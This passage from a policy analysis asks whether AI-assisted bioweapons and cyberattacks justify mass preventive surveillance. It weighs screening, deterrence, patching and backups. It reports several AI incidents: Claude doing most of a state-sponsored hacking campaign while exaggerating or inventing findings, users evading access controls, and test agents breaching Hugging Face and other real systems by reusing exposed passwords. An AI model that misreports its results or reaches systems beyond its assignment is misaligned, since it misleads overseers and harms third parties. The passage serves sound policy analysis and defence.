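The number would rise much more if AI raised other people's success rate to the 20 per cent that Righetti assigns to biologists with doctorates. The table uses Righetti's attempt rates and assumes that everyone who makes a virus releases it, and that one release in five starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.

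| Who succeeds as often as a biologist with a doctorate | People able to make a known virus | Epidemics a year if nobody interferes | Attempts to stop for a yearly risk under 1 per cent | The same, if ten times as many people try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those biologists | 330,000 | 0.003 | None | 69 per cent |
| Science graduates too | 4.1 million | 0.026 | 62 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Everyone who can afford the equipment | 44 million | 0.11 | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |

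On these assumptions, deliberate epidemics would happen about once in 300 years at present, once in 40 years if science graduates matched the biologists, and once in nine or ten years if everyone with the money did. Even the last case is far from the earlier example, in which a billion people could use a weapon and police had to stop 99.8 per cent of attempts. DNA suppliers could also stop some attempts by refusing orders, so police would not have to stop every attempt themselves.

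The number of people who would try is again the least certain figure. An easier method would attract less patient people, so AI could increase both the number of people able to attack and the share of them who try. The last column may therefore be more accurate for an easy method.

### New viruses and the size of an outbreak

In August 2026 a Stanford team reported in *Science* that it had used an AI model to design viruses that do not exist in nature and had made working copies. The viruses infect only bacteria. *Scientific American* reported that they are more than 90 per cent similar to known viruses, and that the model's developers had not trained it on viruses that infect plants or animals.

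The RAND researcher Steph Guerra thinks AI cannot yet design viruses that infect people. She points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) that the *Science* work took elite scientists, excellent equipment and tests of hundreds of designs. She adds that such work would take much less time and effort if a large share of a model's designs reliably worked, and that AI agents operating the design tools could further reduce the need for expertise.

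The present limit exists partly because a developer chose to leave out data on animal viruses as a precaution, and another developer could decide differently. Guerra therefore wants tiered access to the laboratory data most useful for designing dangerous viruses, so that scientists working on treatments could still get it. That would slow some research. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports complaints from other researchers that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments.

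Montague argued that the maker of a new organism would have to test it, and that argument still applies. Better predictions from design tools would shorten the search but would not remove the need to test.

An engineered virus would give about as much warning as a natural one, weeks to months, with the same delay before doctors notice. AI could also shorten the response, because the methods that design proteins for drugs can help design vaccines. But design is no longer the slowest part of the response, and in the 2026 Ebola outbreak most of the wait came after the first doses were ready. Scharfman and Strahle similarly argue that AI helps attackers faster than defenders, because physical defenses improve more slowly than software. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* suggests that defenders still have the advantage only in access to resources, and that even this may soon change. It recommends faster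 vaccine approval and protection that works against many diseases at once.

### What an AI company can see

Most of the equipment for making a virus is common in laboratories, so an observer cannot easily tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. Chatbot conversations might reveal more, since users explain what they want.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. In two of them, researchers wanted Claude's help with gain-of-function work, which means altering a dangerous virus in ways that may make it more harmful, often to study it. A classifier, a program that looks for dangerous biology, flagged a May request for help with a grant application. The researchers had evaded Anthropic's block on users in certain countries and disguised the purpose of their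 work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure what they intended.

Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the case "an incredibly nuanced situation". Somebody planning a secret attack has little reason to apply for a grant, so the grant application suggests an institution with a research programme, whose purpose may have been medical, military or both.

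Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help, but concluded that significant research with both peaceful and military uses has links to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", as Bettelheim and Owens quote it. The cases are therefore weak evidence about lone attackers, though they show that a provider can notice a project before anybody orders materials. How many projects the company missed is unknown, and a banned user can switch to another chatbot. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no log with any provider, though downloadable models are less capable than the best commercial ones.

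Anthropic also said it would need information about users' accounts and institutions to confirm that they are legitimate, and would need to retain data to identify misuse. Such checks resemble the vetting of laboratory staff if they apply only to advanced biology. Reading everyone's conversations for signs of dangerous intent would be much closer to ubiquitous surveillance.

AI may also make suspicious activity harder to pick out by increasing innocent activity. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that more "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, will work with dangerous materials outside the usual safety rules, with intentions that are harmless or unclear. Suppose that one in 1,000 people doing advanced biology at home is planning an attack. If AI brought in ten times as many people but only twice as many plotters, the share would fall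 to one in 5,000. Although the danger would have doubled, police who questioned everybody would have to visit about five times as many innocent people to find each plotter.

GovAI's main concern is accidents, which would also become more common as more people did such work. Preventive policing aims at people who mean harm, so it would do little to prevent accidents by careless hobbyists. Safety training and inspections would help more.

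### Nine layers and four years

In August 2026, RAND published a plan for preventing AI-assisted biological attacks, with Guerra as lead author. According to ScholarPeer, the plan covers only disasters at least roughly ten times as large as Covid-19 and focuses mainly on preventing a release. If size is measured in deaths, the smallest of these disasters would kill about 70 million people, based on the official Covid-19 toll. Seventeen attacks of that size would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

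The plan has nine defenses in four classes: limiting access to dangerous information, making materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. Controls on sensitive biological data belong to the first class. The plan includes preparation for outbreaks under deterrence.

Guerra describes two kinds of deterrence. If investigators can trace an engineered virus to its maker, attackers who fear punishment may hold back. If countries have shown that they can contain outbreaks quickly, attackers who want mass deaths may decide an attack would fail. Only the second could influence people in the apocalyptic residual, whom punishment would not deter, and it requires countries to have contained real outbreaks.

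The analysts sort attackers into six profiles, from a person or small group with few resources to a state that nearly matches the United States in AI and biology. According to ScholarPeer, controls on information and materials may stop a poorly trained individual. They mostly can't stop a state, though a state has more to lose from retaliation. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt.

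| Attacker | Controls on information and materials | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual with little training | May be enough | Weak if the person does not mind dying or being caught |
| Ideologically driven group | Fairly effective, less so if the group is rich | Weak |
| State programme | Mostly ineffective | Stronger |

A rich group with an ideology is the most difficult case. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and no fear of punishment, and a similar group might get past many controls. Ordinary detective work has a better chance against such a group than against a lone attacker, because one of the members might talk. A government can then investigate the group on a tip without watching the rest of the population.

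The hardest of the nine defenses would take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Guerra says cooperation with China is particularly important. Bettelheim and Owens report a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 per cent thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons or will do so within two to three years. If both estimates are right, the danger could grow a year or more before the slowest defenses are finished. A government would shorten that gap by starting with screening and data controls, which take less time.

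### Applying the six premises

Experts disagree about how much AI has already increased biological risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concludes that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) finds that chatbots can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Guerra told Axios that AI has luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

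These verdicts are less contradictory than they look, because people can be guided through a process and still fail to finish it. The Active Site participants had AI guidance for eight weeks, and 4 of 77 completed the core tasks. Brent and McKelvey's conclusion would be much more alarming if a trial with current models found that 30 or 40 per cent completed them.

| Premise | Late 2026 | What would tip it |
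|---|---|---|
| Many people could do it, and nobody can list them or keep the materials from them | Partly true | AI or robots that let ordinary graduates succeed as often as trained biologists |
| The harm is too great to absorb | True of the worst cases, probably not of the average one | Tools that reliably design new viruses able to infect people |
| No countermeasure works | False in principle, but few countries have enough protection in place | A virus that existing kinds of protection could not slow |
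| Preparations leave no distinctive signature | False where attackers need to order DNA and suppliers screen orders | DNA machines in private hands that run without authorization |
| Some attackers cannot be deterred | True | Already met |
| Close watching would stop nearly all attacks | Uncertain | Methods that take days instead of weeks would make it false |

The premise about countermeasures is false because filters, masks and vaccines could together slow many epidemics enough to control them. But until governments pay to put these protections in place, a society that suffered an attack would be nearly as exposed as if no countermeasure existed.

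Close surveillance is more likely to stop someone making a virus than someone making Bostrom's kitchen-sink bomb, because making a virus takes weeks and the equipment stays visible. It would work best against a beginner at home, where growing cells is unusual, and worst against a professional biologist, whose preparations could look like normal work. Righetti estimates that people with doctorates make over half of the attempts by people able to succeed, so cameras in every home would miss much of the danger, and checks inside laboratories would catch more of it.

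Preventive policing of nearly everyone is therefore not yet the only defense against AI-assisted biology. The main reason is that suppliers can screen some materials, which makes two of the premises false for anyone who has to buy them.

*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that governments should agree on clear triggers for action before a crisis. The premises suggest three possible triggers. One is a laboratory trial in which current models make beginners several times more likely to succeed. Another is a design tool that reliably produces viruses able to infect human cells. A third is a test in which most suppliers again fill disguised orders for dangerous DNA, as they did for Esvelt's group.

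The first two would let more people do greater harm, but would not by themselves remove the other defenses. If suppliers had closed the gaps in screening by then, governments could still concentrate on people who order suspicious DNA. If the gaps remained and private machines could make the same DNA without authorization, the case against watching everyone would depend on filters and vaccines that are not yet in place and on doubts about whether watching would work.

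## Where AI-enabled cyberattacks fall

Preparing a cyberattack can leave even less trace than engineering a biological virus, because all the work can happen on one computer and there is no DNA to order. If a cyberattack could kill as many people as an engineered virus might, the case for watching everyone would be strong. Past attacks have done far less harm, mostly because people could repair what the attackers had broken. AI is making attacks cheaper and faster, but the need for policing depends more on whether AI also makes recovery harder.

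### What it now takes to break in

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make a computer do something its owner does not want. Attacks on well-defended organisations used to need teams of experienced people, many of them working for states.

AI can now do most of the work of a cyberattack. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The group got into a handful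 of its targets. Claude exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

The attackers were well-funded professionals, so the campaign is good evidence of how much labour AI saves a skilled team. It is weaker evidence of how much AI helps beginners, although Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests and puts the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mainly in writing exploits.

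The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so they may have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, also tried the model, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Newer measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months up to February 2026, which is about a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

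On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder test, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. By comparison, Righetti estimates that the equipment to make a virus costs at least $10,000.

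A real company would have been harder to attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and no security team was responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup mistake gave the model more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for an older OpenAI model, but none in the hardest class.

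### Who gets these abilities

Companies can limit who uses their strongest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity and at first limited its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in the summer of 2026 that the best downloadable models matched the hacking ability of commercial ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, anybody could download a model as capable at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra starting sometime between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether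 downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

Criminals are already using the cheaper models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks exploited only known weaknesses and mostly succeeded against organisations that had neglected basic precautions. AI lets attackers try more targets for less money.

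### Widespread failures that people recovered from

Three events show how far a computer failure can spread and how quickly people have been able to repair it.

| Event | What happened | Extent | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | A worm scrambled files and demanded payment | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | A researcher halted the spread the same day, but English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments |
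| NotPetya, June 2017 | Malicious software erased data, first in Ukraine and then worldwide | About $10 billion of damage | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt 45,000 PCs in ten days |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A security company sent out a faulty update | 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and nearly all the machines were running within ten days |

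All three were common-mode failures, in which many machines fail together because they share a faulty part. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing their computers. If each runs different software, about ten will fail in a typical year, and their patients can go to a hospital nearby. If all 1,000 depend on one supplier that has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing, no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and every hospital fails at once in the other. The average number of failures a year is the same, but when the supplier fails there is no working hospital to send patients to.

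Even so, none of the three came near Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which in economic terms means halving world output. World output in 2017 was about $80 trillion, so it would have taken 4,000 attacks as damaging as NotPetya that year to do damage worth half of it. Damage and lost output are different measures, but the gap is very wide.

Cyberattacks kill people. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware, which locks up computers until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled American hospital patients from 2016 to 2021. They counted only patients on Medicare, a public insurance program, so the full toll was higher.

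### Power, water and hospitals

An attack on a power grid could do more harm than one on office computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The equipment was intact, so engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within six hours.

Software can also break machinery. The Stuxnet worm is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. Large power transformers can take a year or more to replace, so a utility that lost many at once could not restore service by reinstalling software. Without power, water pumps would stop, and hospitals would depend on generators with a few days' fuel.

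Puerto Rico gives some idea of the toll. Hurricane Maria wrecked the island's grid in September 2017 and left many people without electricity for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over the next six months, or about 0.09 per cent of the population. The storm did other damage too, so a blackout alone might kill fewer. But Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from elsewhere, and a country would get much less help if its neighbours had also lost power. Bostrom's threshold is more than 150 times Puerto Rico's excess death rate.

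NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, which is a reason to be cautious about their tone, but the test results are consistent with their warning.

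### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Billions of devices use the same few cryptographic algorithms to keep messages secret and check who sent them, so cryptography is shared more widely than any single program. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led each company to flaws in some of the algorithms that keep online traffic secure. The flaws are mathematical, so repairing one program would not remove them. The companies told the US government first, are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public.

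Earlier findings had been less serious. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the standard cipher AES. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

US standards-setters had already approved replacements for the vulnerable algorithms because they feared that future quantum computers would break them. These "post-quantum" algorithms use different mathematics. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies backed a faster switch to the new algorithms in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

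Switching to the new standards will not protect messages that somebody has already copied and can decode later. The defenders were also fortunate to have a replacement ready, because they had prepared for a different danger. If somebody found a similar weakness in the new standards, there might be no tested replacement. HAWK, which was only a candidate, was designed to resist quantum computers but did not survive an AI-assisted search.

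### Hidden preparation and visible attacks

Most of the preparation for an AI-enabled cyberattack can stay private. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign because the attackers used its service, and it would have seen nothing if they had used a downloaded model.

An AI-enabled cyberattack has to cross a network to reach its victims, and network owners can watch for it with the same sensors and decoys that detect worms. They can block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it. Network monitoring is therefore more a countermeasure than a form of policing, as long as it looks for attacks and doesn't record what everybody reads.

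Warning time varies widely. A worm like Slammer can do most of its damage within minutes. A break-in at one company takes longer, because the intruder has to explore the network, find the important machines and copy or damage what is on them. In AISI's test, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attack of that length starting at 7 p.m. would end soon after midnight, before the day staff came in. Nobody was watching the simulated network, so the test could not show whether an alert team would have stopped the attack.

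### Patching before attackers strike

Attackers have become much faster at using newly published flaws. The security company Mandiant found that they took an average of 63 days to start using a flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Another firm, VulnCheck, found that of the flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2025, attackers had used about a third on or before the day of publication.

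Organisations patch more slowly than that. In 2024 the telecoms company Verizon reported that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. If the number of unfixed flaws halved every 55 days, about 94 per cent would still be open on day five. To get that down to 10 per cent, the number would have to halve every day and a half. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that in December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to patch within hours.

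Patching that quickly has its own risks. The CrowdStrike failure came from a security update sent to millions of machines at once. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of them first and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99 per cent would have gone an extra hour without an update meant to protect them.

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and officials had no evidence linking the outages. The outages are therefore weak evidence that hurried patching does widespread damage, though it clearly can.

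Some equipment cannot be patched at all. Hospital scanners and factory controllers may run for decades on software that its maker no longer supports. Their owners can still put them on a separate network, which is one of several protections that work against flaws nobody has discovered yet:

- **Backups** let an organisation rebuild after an attack, if the attacker cannot reach them. NotPetya destroyed nearly every copy of the directory Maersk needed to run its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it.
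- **Segmentation** divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. If 10,000 machines sit in 20 sealed-off groups, one break-in exposes 500 of them.
- **Memory-safe programming languages** rule out a common class of mistakes in how programs handle memory. Google reported that such mistakes fell from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, as its engineers wrote more of the new code in these languages.
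- **Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. A small operating-system core called seL4 has such a proof. The proof took about 20 times as many lines as the program, and a proof cannot help if the specification itself overlooks a danger.

### The defenders' head start

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and the companies that build the models can give them access first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that since October qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to the company's most capable models.

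This advantage lasts roughly as long as downloadable models take to catch up. If defenders found every flaw on the first day and organisations then patched at the pace Verizon measured, about 22 per cent of the flaws would still be open after four months and about 7 per cent after seven. The head start therefore helps organisations that patch quickly much more than those that patch slowly.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can use up the supply of flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software predicts at high levels of investment. The strongest AI model of the time found almost nothing new in curl, which had already been through several AI searches. Most software is far from that point. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely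 used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The Linux project counts almost any bug fix that might affect security as a vulnerability, so probably few of these were serious.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, still expects AI to favour attackers for now because defenders cannot use it as freely. A hospital that lets an AI agent reconfigure its network must deal with the consequences if the agent breaks something, while an attacker does not care. But Martin also notes that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks. The increase in attacks the NCSC has seen since September could mean that defenders are losing their lead, or only that criminals have found an easier way to reach careless targets.

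### Applying the six premises

| Premise | Late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many people could do it, and nobody can list them or keep the materials from them | True for poorly defended targets, and likely to spread to better-defended ones | Capable models are available to download |
| The harm is too great to absorb | Not so far | People have repaired the damage within days or weeks |
| No countermeasure works | False | Backups, segmentation and patches all help, though many organisations lack them |
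| Preparations leave no distinctive signature | Mostly true | The work can happen on a private computer |
| Some attackers cannot be deterred | True | Some people would attack whatever the penalty, though most criminals want money |
| Close watching would stop nearly all attacks | Doubtful | The work looks like ordinary computer use |

Two of the premises about need, those on harm and countermeasures, are in dispute.

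The case that the harm could become too great rests on automation and shared weaknesses. An attacker once needed a team for each difficult target. If a break-in cost $168 in computing, attempts on 1,000 utilities would cost $168,000. If many of those utilities used the same control equipment, one flaw might let an attacker into all of them. Damaged transformers would take months to replace. A cyberattack could also weaken defenses against other threats, for example by switching off the software that screens DNA orders.

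But few people with the skill to attack have wanted destruction on that scale. Ransomware gangs need victims who can still pay. Utilities use varied equipment, which limits how far one flaw can reach, and many can still run some machinery by hand. Even Puerto Rico's long blackout did not come close to Bostrom's threshold. A government might still find a smaller disaster intolerable. If it set its own threshold at 10,000 deaths, it could reasonably count a coordinated attack on power grids as too harmful.

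The premise about countermeasures is easier to reject. People can restore a backup after a cyberattack, or disconnect a water plant from the internet while engineers run it by hand, and neither measure has an equivalent against a biological virus. Stuxnet reached a plant that had no internet connection, but disconnection still makes an attack much harder. Defenders of the premise can point out that a system is only as safe as its weakest machine, that slow patching has persisted for decades despite constant warnings, and that some owners will never replace old equipment unless forced to. But those are reasons for regulators to set deadlines and inspect utilities, as fire inspectors do with buildings.

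Even if one attack could do intolerable harm, a government would have cheaper options than watching everyone. Surveillance might also fail to stop attacks. One of Bostrom's freedom tags would show a person typing, and software would have to tell malicious code from the work of millions of programmers and students. The surveillance would also miss attackers in countries that did not take part, who can reach victims over the network without crossing a border.

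### Attacks that nobody planned

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 had no malicious person behind them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Martin's September report adds that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Fortune reported that by mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved.

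Preventive policing would have missed these incidents because nobody intended an attack. A camera on the engineer running the test would have shown ordinary work. Bostrom's Type-0 category covers accidents, but he had in mind an experiment that goes wrong once, whereas a company may run thousands of agents at the same time.

The companies running the model are best placed to stop such an incident. They can keep tests off the internet, limit which passwords an agent can reach, and have software halt an agent that leaves its assigned network. These measures require the companies to watch their own machines closely, and governments could inspect whether they do so without watching people at home. Victims' defenses work as well as they would against a criminal, since changing an exposed password keeps out an AI agent whether or not anybody sent it.
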